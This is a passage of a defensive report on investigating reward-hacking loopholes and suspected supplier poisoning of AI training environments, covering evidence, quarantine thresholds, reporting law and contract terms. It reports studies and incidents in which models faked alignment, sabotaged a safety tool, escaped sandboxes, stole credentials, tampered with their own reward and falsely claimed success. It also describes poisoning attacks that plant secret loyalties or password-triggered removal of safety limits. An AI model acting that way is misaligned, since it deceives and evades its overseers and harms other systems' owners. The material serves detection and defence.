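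A lab can also collect data by asking engineers to plant loopholes in copies of environments and mixing them with accidental ones from its own files. Abdelmaksoud's team plans a similar test of its scores for intent, using datasets with errors that the researchers insert and label as natural or strategic. Suppose a certain finding turns up in 20 of 40 planted cases and 2 of 200 accidental ones. It is an estimated 50 times as common in planted cases, but the uncertainty in the count of 2 alone would allow anything from about 14 to 400 times. As Abdelmaksoud and colleagues concede about their own plan, simulated manipulation may not resemble the real thing. An engineer who plants a loophole in an afternoon has less time and a different motive than a bribed contractor with six months.

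They also point out that the second step depends on the first, since someone who mistakes a correct entry for an error may go on to call it deceptive. Similarly, if the policy had actually learned the task, every later ratio in the calculation would be meaningless.

### Evidence that an attacker can arrange

An attacker who knows what signs investigators look for can avoid leaving many of them, as Jia Tan did with xz, and no method fully solves this problem. Abdelmaksoud's team looks for many different kinds of signs, on the theory that avoiding all of them is harder than avoiding any one. For environments, that probably means checking sources that no single person controls, such as the supplier's repository, the hosting service's logs and another customer's copy.

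Framing is worse, because it can turn a careful investigation against an innocent company. A supplier's competitor, or an intruder who wants to hide, could plant a flaw and leave clues that lead to someone else. Comments and coding style can be faked as easily as the author's name in the 2003 Linux log. If anyone could have produced a clue, its likelihood ratio between "the supplier did it" and "someone made it look that way" is close to 1, however incriminating it seems. Choosing between them then depends on who had access and on evidence that a framer couldn't have made.

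Very obvious clues are weak grounds for suspecting that someone framed the supplier, because some culprits are careless and a guilty supplier could make the same argument. It is better to look for positive evidence of a third party, such as an unexplained login, a stolen credential or a difference that appears only in one customer's copy.

### The first explanation

Investigators also tend to stay with their first idea. Two incidents in 2026 looked similar from outside because in both, an OpenAI model got out of a test and attacked a real system. In one, Irregular had mistakenly left internet access on during an evaluation. In the other, at OpenAI, models exploited an unknown vulnerability in a package proxy. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* warns against treating the two as the same. An investigator who had just worked on the first case could easily have mistaken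 the second for another misconfiguration.

It helps if the investigator lists the competing explanations before reading the grader's history. For each one, the list should state what the investigator would expect to find if it were true and what would count against it. In the invented case, the explanations would include leftover debugging code, a packaging script, a compromised starting model, an intruder, an insider, a decision by the supplier and an attempt to frame the supplier. The investigator should also write down each ratio before learning the result, because it is hard to call a finding weak after it has confirmed a suspicion. Reviewers who don't know the supplier's name can then assess the code and rollouts separately, as in the blinded procedure for counting anomalies.

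### Graded verdicts

A graded scale suits this evidence better than a verdict of guilty or innocent, which would force the investigator to claim more than the evidence allows. A scale can also keep the question of intent separate from who was responsible. How certain a lab needs to be before it acts depends on the downsides of each response, which the next section covers.

| Verdict | What it requires |
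|---|---|
| Accidental | A mundane cause that reproduces the flaw, such as a script that skips a cleaning step, with no finding left unexplained |
| Probably accidental | A plausible mundane cause that nobody has reproduced, and a probability of intent below about 20 per cent across the whole plausible range |
| Undetermined | A range that falls on both sides, or missing records that would have settled the question |
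| Probably deliberate | A probability above about 80 per cent across the whole range, at least one provenance finding and one independent finding about the rewarded behaviour, and failed attempts to confirm each innocent explanation |
| Deliberate, author unknown | Code with no honest purpose that entered outside the normal process, as in Linux in 2003, and agreement among blinded reviewers |
| Deliberate, author identified | All of the above, plus evidence of authorship that a framer couldn't have made, such as independent login records that match payments, or a confession that fits the details |

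The percentages are conventions, and a lab could reasonably choose others. It matters more that the whole range clears the threshold. The invented case is undetermined even with all three findings at full value, although 55 per cent sounds like "more likely than not". If the two strongest findings come from the same lines, the case stays undetermined until someone finds the developer who left the debugging code in, or shows that no developer did.

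"Undetermined" may be the most common honest verdict on cases with one or two odd findings. The investigator will be pressed for a firmer one, by the purchasing team because it has to decide whether to renew a contract and by the supplier because it wants its name cleared. The investigator should state in the report which missing record would change the odds most, such as the packaging system's log for the day of delivery, and request that first. The lab should keep the delivered image, the rollouts and the written list of explanations, because a case can take a year to resolve, as the Oregon case did. If the same contractor's name turns up in a second undetermined case, the investigator should check whether the two cases share a template, then reopen the first and assess them together.

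## How should the response differ, and what should be done before the cause is known?

A lab usually has to act before it knows whether a loophole was accidental or planted, and in many cases the cause will stay undetermined. Both call for the same first steps, so the lab can take those without waiting for an answer. The responses differ later, mainly in how much past training they cover and whom the lab tells.

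### Steps that fit either cause

The lab should stop training on the environment. Losing one environment out of a thousand does almost no harm to the run, and a sampler like the one in the Avalon-M1 run would otherwise keep giving that environment a larger share of training. The rest of the run can usually continue if someone saves a checkpoint first.

The lab should also save the rollouts, the checkpoints and the exact grader build. The most useful checkpoints are the last one before the environment joined the run, the last one before the climb, and the current one. The grader build includes the container image identified by its hash, the package versions and the settings, plus the model's version and prompt if the grader is a language model. A company that hosts a judge model may withdraw it at any time, so it is worth having the judge rescore a few hundred rollouts straight away. The lab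 also needs the log of which rollouts went into which update to work out how much this environment contributed to the model.

The lab also has to switch off automatic deletion. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced online by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, notes that information about an incident is often scattered and that systems may overwrite it before anyone notices a problem. The saved copies should go somewhere that neither the supplier nor the lab's own environment team can change them, since one of the lab's repairs may have introduced the flaw. An engineer who finds a leaked answer file should delete it only from a copy of the environment, because the original file's owner, date and image layer are evidence.

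Then the lab has to measure what the policy has learned. It can compare the saved checkpoints on graded tasks from other suppliers, on tasks with a known loophole, and in ordinary conversation. Suppose the policy exploited a known loophole in 2 per cent of attempts before the climb and now does so in 10 per cent. Other environments may have contributed to the rise, so the lab can train a short branch from the earlier checkpoint without the suspect environment and see whether the rate still goes up.

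Good scores on a repaired task don't show what the policy has learned. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measure how far a model pursues reward for its own sake by instilling contrasting beliefs in it. They recall an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. An investigator faces a similar ambiguity. The policy may do the repaired task honestly because the prompt asks for it, or only because the loophole is gone.

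### What accidental hacking does to a model

Two Anthropic studies suggest that a loophole can damage a model even if nobody planted it. The earlier one, from November 2025, is the experiment by MacDiarmid and others that Zarov's team cites. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards and trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and pretend to be aligned, although nobody had trained it to deceive.

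When the researchers asked this model to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. A lab should therefore not use a suspect policy, or models derived from it, to review rollouts in the investigation of that policy. After safety training based on human feedback, the model behaved well in conversation but was still misaligned when it wrote code.

In the second study, from August 2026, Qi and colleagues trained a model the size of Anthropic's large Claude Opus models on 80 production environments that the company knew were hackable. They put the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, into simulations of that summer's real break-ins by AI models. It escaped its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other companies' systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological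 weapons. The checkpoint it was trained from never carried out an unauthorised attack.

Outside graded tasks, Hacker-Opus behaved like an ordinary Claude model. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that the model refused to help a user with a terrorist plot or to "go rogue" when someone tried to persuade it. But it did such things when it was told in the prompt that it would be graded and could see a grader in its environment. Anthropic found no sign of self-preservation, sabotage of research, or attempts to gain reward beyond the current task.

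This study used eighty environments chosen for their flaws, which should change a model much more than one flawed environment among a thousand, and the evidence comes from one company's model in simulations. The two studies also reached different results on sabotage, for reasons that are not clear. Both found that a hacking model can look fine in conversation. A lab that only chatted with a suspect checkpoint would probably have passed both models, so the tests should include coding tasks and prompts that mention a grader.

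Why the misbehaviour stayed within graded tasks is an open question. Astral Codex Ten offers a tentative explanation based on an earlier experiment by Owain Evans and others. A model trained to write insecure code became immoral in general, but not when the user asked for the code as part of a cybersecurity class. Perhaps a model that sees cheating as what the situation calls for has no reason to think of itself as immoral. Anthropic's 2025 results fit this idea. Prompts that strictly forbade reward hacking during training made the other misbehaviour worse, while prompts that allowed it greatly reduced that misbehaviour. The company says it uses these permissive "inoculation prompts" when it trains Claude, as a backstop against hacks it has missed.

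Inoculation probably does little against poisoning. It changes what the model learns from cheating, but a policy rewarded for praising one company may not treat that praise as cheating. Such a preference may also spread further than an exploit does. The blogger Nostalgebraist, whom Astral Codex Ten discusses, suspects that quick habits such as a clickbait writing style carry over from training to everyday use, while elaborate plans such as break-ins stay in graded settings. This guess comes from daily work with two models, but it is a reason to check a suspect policy for odd preferences in ordinary conversation.

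The damage can also reach other models. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four training games with built-in loopholes. In one, models reported whether their own answers were correct, and when audits were rare, they learned to claim success even when they were wrong. Exploits learned in one game generally carried over to others and helped models find new exploits faster. When the team fine-tuned a student model on a cheating teacher's output, the student cheated more. A lab should therefore list every model that has learned from the suspect policy's output.

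### If the loophole looks accidental

The response to ordinary reward hacking is to repair the grader, test the repair, tell the supplier and resume training. Testing means running the repaired grader on known good solutions and the saved exploits, then instructing a model to try to cheat it again. Reading the new code isn't enough, especially if a language model wrote it. In Rajan's audit, most of the model-written tests that gave a clear result rejected the correct fix. Even if the grader rejects all 300 saved exploits, it could still accept up to about 1 per cent of similar ones.

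Repairing the grader doesn't undo what the policy has already learned, and further training may be slow to undo it. Suppose honest attempts pass 2 per cent of the time. Before the exploit spread, about 28 per cent of groups of 16 rollouts contained a pass and could teach the policy something. If the policy now tries the exploit in 95 per cent of rollouts and the repaired grader rejects it, only one rollout in 1,000 passes, and fewer than 2 per cent of groups contain a pass. Resuming from the last checkpoint before the exploit spread then often takes less compute. If only a few per cent of rollouts used the exploit and the tests on other tasks look normal, the lab can continue from the current checkpoint.

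The lab should send the supplier the exploiting rollout and the repair immediately, because the supplier may have sold the same environment to other labs and can identify which of its other tasks use the same template.

### If someone may have planted it

When the evidence starts to point to poisoning, the lab should set aside every environment from the same source, including those with normal reward curves, because the poisoned runs by Guo and colleagues had normal curves too. The source may be a company, one contractor's account or an outside package. If the lab suspects a package, it has to check every supplier that used it. If it suspects a contractor, it should ask whether that person has worked for other suppliers.

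Suspected poisoning also calls for rolling back further than an accident does. Suppose a supplier's first environments joined a run at step 2,000 and the anomalous climb began at step 7,000. For an accident, the lab would return to a checkpoint shortly before step 7,000. For suspected poisoning, it should return to one before step 2,000, since the supplier's other environments may have been shaping the model from then on without visible signs. If the supplier also sold data for earlier fine-tuning, or an earlier model in the same family trained on its tasks, the last clean checkpoint predates the run.

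The lab can reduce the risk of losing another 5,000 steps by starting a clean branch from before step 2,000 while it keeps the original run on hold, then choosing between them when the evidence arrives. A later rollback point is defensible if records that the suspect couldn't edit show when the intrusion happened, just as the malicious LiteLLM packages are known to have been available for 40 minutes. Without such records, harmless early work proves little, because a patient attacker may begin that way, as Jia Tan did.

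The security team should be involved because the environment's code ran on the lab's machines. It should check whether the containers contacted outside addresses and replace any credentials they could have read. Lawyers need to advise on how to preserve evidence and what the contract allows. If there are signs of a break-in or a foreign government's involvement, the lab may also need to contact the police or a national security agency.

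Telling the supplier is harder, because a guilty employee could delete messages and an intruder in control of the supplier's accounts could read the lab's email. The lab can instead phone a senior person at the supplier, outside the development team, and ask for all records to be preserved without naming the environment. But if the supplier is a victim, its other customers stay exposed until the lab tells it, and its logs may expire, so the lab should delay full disclosure for days rather than months.

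| | Accidental loophole | Suspected poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Environments to check | Those that share the template or grading library | Everything from the source, including quiet ones |
| Where training resumes | Before the exploit spread, or the current checkpoint if it hardly spread | Before the first delivery |
| Tests on the model | Exploits in other graded tasks | The same, plus triggers and odd preferences in ordinary use |
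| Telling the supplier | At once, with the rollout and the repair | After securing the records, through a separate channel |
| Who is involved | Environment team | Also security staff and lawyers, possibly state authorities |
| Return of the environment | After the repair passes its tests | After the investigation clears the source |

### Removing a behaviour nobody can find

To search the model for triggers, the investigator collects unusual phrases, names and formats from all the prompts the source delivered, adds them to ordinary requests, and compares the suspect policy with a clean checkpoint. Formal and casual wording both need testing too, because in another of IBM's games, models learned to behave safely or unsafely depending on the style of the prompt.

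Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) proposes research on preventing three kinds of attack that use poisoned data. Two of them give a model a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden goal such as advancing one person's interests, which operates either all the time or only after a password is given. The third uses a password to remove the model's safety limits. Forethought, a research group, thinks these attacks could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research, because a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on to its successors.

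The proposals sort companies by their security. Under Plan A, a company prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, audits each trained model, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all the data that went into it. Plan B lacks the data record. Plan C has only the audits, and Forethought suspects this is where frontier companies are now. For each plan, a red team would try to poison a model undetected and a blue team would try to catch it, each improving in response to the other. Forethought would put about 55 per cent of additional effort into Plan B, 40 per cent into Plan A and 5 per cent into Plan C. It considers Plan A the better long-term defence, but expects companies to rely on Plan B if very capable AI arrives within a few years.

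Without a data record, a lab that wants to remove everything from a particular supplier has to rely on purchase orders and training logs, which an insider may have edited, and it can't be sure that its rollback point is clean.

Forethought also suggests ways to deal with a password that nobody has found. The lab could train ten passwords of its own into the model and then train them out, in the hope that this also removes the attacker's. Or it could install a master password that overrides all others and include it whenever the model runs. These are untested ideas in what Forethought calls a rough research note. If the lab has a clean checkpoint, going back to it is safer, because it works even if nobody finds the trigger.

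### How sure must a lab be before it quarantines a source?

Quarantining a source means setting aside everything it delivered until the investigation ends. Let $p$ be the probability that someone poisoned those deliveries, $C_1$ the cost of a needless quarantine and $C_2$ the cost of missing a real poisoning. The expected cost of quarantining is $(1-p)C_1$ and the expected cost of carrying on is $pC_2$, so the lab should quarantine when

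$$p > \frac{C_1}{C_1 + C_2}$$

Suppose setting aside a supplier's environments for a few weeks costs \$400,000 in lost training and staff time, and a missed poisoning would cost \$20 million in retraining and withdrawn products. The lab should then act when the odds of poisoning exceed 1 to 50, which is a probability of 1/51, or about 2 per cent. Starting from the middle prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the evidence needs a combined likelihood ratio of more than 20. In the invented case from the previous section, the cluster alone falls far short of that, but the delivered grader that differs from the repository is enough.

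The formula assumes that a quarantine prevents the whole loss. If the model has already absorbed part of the poison and the quarantine prevents only half the loss, the threshold rises to 1/26, or about 4 per cent. The rule also becomes absurd if $C_2$ is extremely large. At a ratio of 1 to 10,000, the middle prior alone would justify a quarantine, so the lab would quarantine every supplier with an ordinary loophole. A lab that believes the ratio is that extreme should check all bought environments before training instead of waiting for anomalous curves.

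Each measure has its own costs and therefore its own threshold. The ratios below are invented.

| Measure | Cost if mistaken, compared with the cost of wrongly not acting | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training on one environment | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Set aside everything from the source | 1 to 50 | 2% |
| Roll back to before the first delivery | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| Accuse the supplier | 4 to 1 | 80% |

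In the invented case, the differing copy raised the probability of a planted loophole to 6 per cent, which justifies setting aside the source's other environments but not yet a rollback. With all three findings counted at full value, the probability was 55 per cent, which justifies the rollback as well but falls short of the 80 per cent needed for an accusation. An accusation also has to rest on the probability that this particular supplier or its staff poisoned the deliveries, which was only 22 per cent, whereas a precaution depends on the probability that anyone did.

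Precautions need much less proof than accusations because the lab bears most of the consequences and can reverse them, for example by restoring the removed environments two weeks later. A small company that is falsely accused can lose its other customers, and a contractor can lose their livelihood. A later apology may not restore either. False accusations also harm the lab, since suppliers who expect them will be slower to report their own bugs.

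Mistaking deliberate poisoning for ordinary reward hacking can go unnoticed for longer than the reverse mistake. The hidden behaviour stays in the lab's model and may spread to any model that learns from its output.

A quarantine can still harm the supplier if people hear of it, as they did when Meta suspended its work with Mercor. The lab should give a neutral reason, such as a review of build records, tell only those who need to know, and set a date for reconsidering. The harm grows with time, so a quarantine that did little damage in two weeks may not be worth continuing for six months on the same weak evidence.

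### Does a lab have to report it?

Under all three sets of rules examined here, duties depend on harm or on the model's behaviour, not on whether a supplier acted deliberately.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury caused by loss of control or by theft or alteration of a model's weights, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to evade controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
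| New York's RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risk |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to which the model contributed | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Californian law in a database of AI policy documents, places a duty to report on developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. It defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than \$1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A poisoned environment that a lab catches during training will almost never meet this definition. Deception by a model is reportable if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. So an accidental loophole that taught a model to evade its developer's monitoring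 might be reportable, while proven sabotage that had done no harm yet would not be.

According to California State Assembly staff, one change to the bill narrowed some incident categories to those that actually result in harm. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law didn't cover the OpenAI incident, in which models escaped a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, the legislator behind the law, calls that a mistake. A flaw found in a grader surely falls outside the law too, since a real break-in did.

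OpenAI has since asked for an amendment that would require monitoring models during training or evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The amendment would cover more accidents during training, but it still wouldn't cover a supplier's tampering unless the model then attacked someone.

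California's law took effect in January 2026, with penalties of up to \$1 million per violation for large developers, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's law received its final signature in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and takes effect in January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72-hour reporting clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer can therefore miss the deadline while still investigating the cause. It may argue that someone else, such as a supplier, is responsible for the harm, but it must still report the incident. Illinois has also passed a law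 with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page quotes the definition of a serious incident, which is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of several listed harms. A recital of the Act, which the institute also reproduces, refers to incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, so harm during training could count. The code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, starting when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of involvement is enough.

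The initial report on an incident describes the chain of events. The company adds a root cause analysis later, when it can, with updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Evidence of poisoning would belong in the root cause analysis, which may also include patterns in near misses. The code defines these as situations where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A poisoned environment that a lab caught in time might fit that definition, but the code covers such patterns only in reports on real incidents.

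Some companies may hesitate to report for fear that it looks like an admission. Under the code, reporting is not an admission, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that it remains to be seen whether this holds in practice. A lab that finds a planted loophole before it causes harm probably has no duty under any of these rules to tell the authorities or to warn other labs that bought the same environment. Laws on computer crime or data breaches may still apply, which is another reason to involve lawyers early.

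### What to put in the contract

Much of what an investigator needs belongs to the supplier, and access is easier to agree on before anyone suspects anything. A column in SC Media suggests terms for buyers of AI evaluations, most of which would also suit training environments, though nobody seems to have tried them there.

The most useful clause would require suppliers to report flaws they find later. A typical incident clause covers only the customer's own project, so a supplier that discovers a faulty grading library while working for one lab need not tell the others. The column proposes requiring suppliers to notify every customer whose work passed through the faulty component, but only about material defects, so customers don't hear about every bug. The notice should name the affected runs and dates, the control that failed, and any evidence still missing.

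The dated run records described earlier help only if the supplier has to check them, so the column also proposes a right to demand that check. Labs should extend this right to every delivery that passed through a given account. The column warns that logs expire and that configurations change without any record of which jobs used them. Five years would be a sensible minimum for keeping these records, because the EU code requires companies to keep their incident documentation for that long, and a root-cause analysis may depend on the supplier's records.

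A lab should add audit rights to its supplier contracts, covering the repository history, the hosting service's access logs and the identities of the people who wrote each task, including subcontractors. It also needs the right to suspend use of an environment without breaching the contract. If a supplier objects that its code is a trade secret, an independent auditor could inspect the code without showing it to the lab. The lab could pay for storage if a small supplier says it can't afford to keep these records.

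The lab should be able to use its audit rights without alleging misconduct, and should use them on a few randomly chosen deliveries each year. Requests for records are then routine, so a request won't warn someone the lab suspects.
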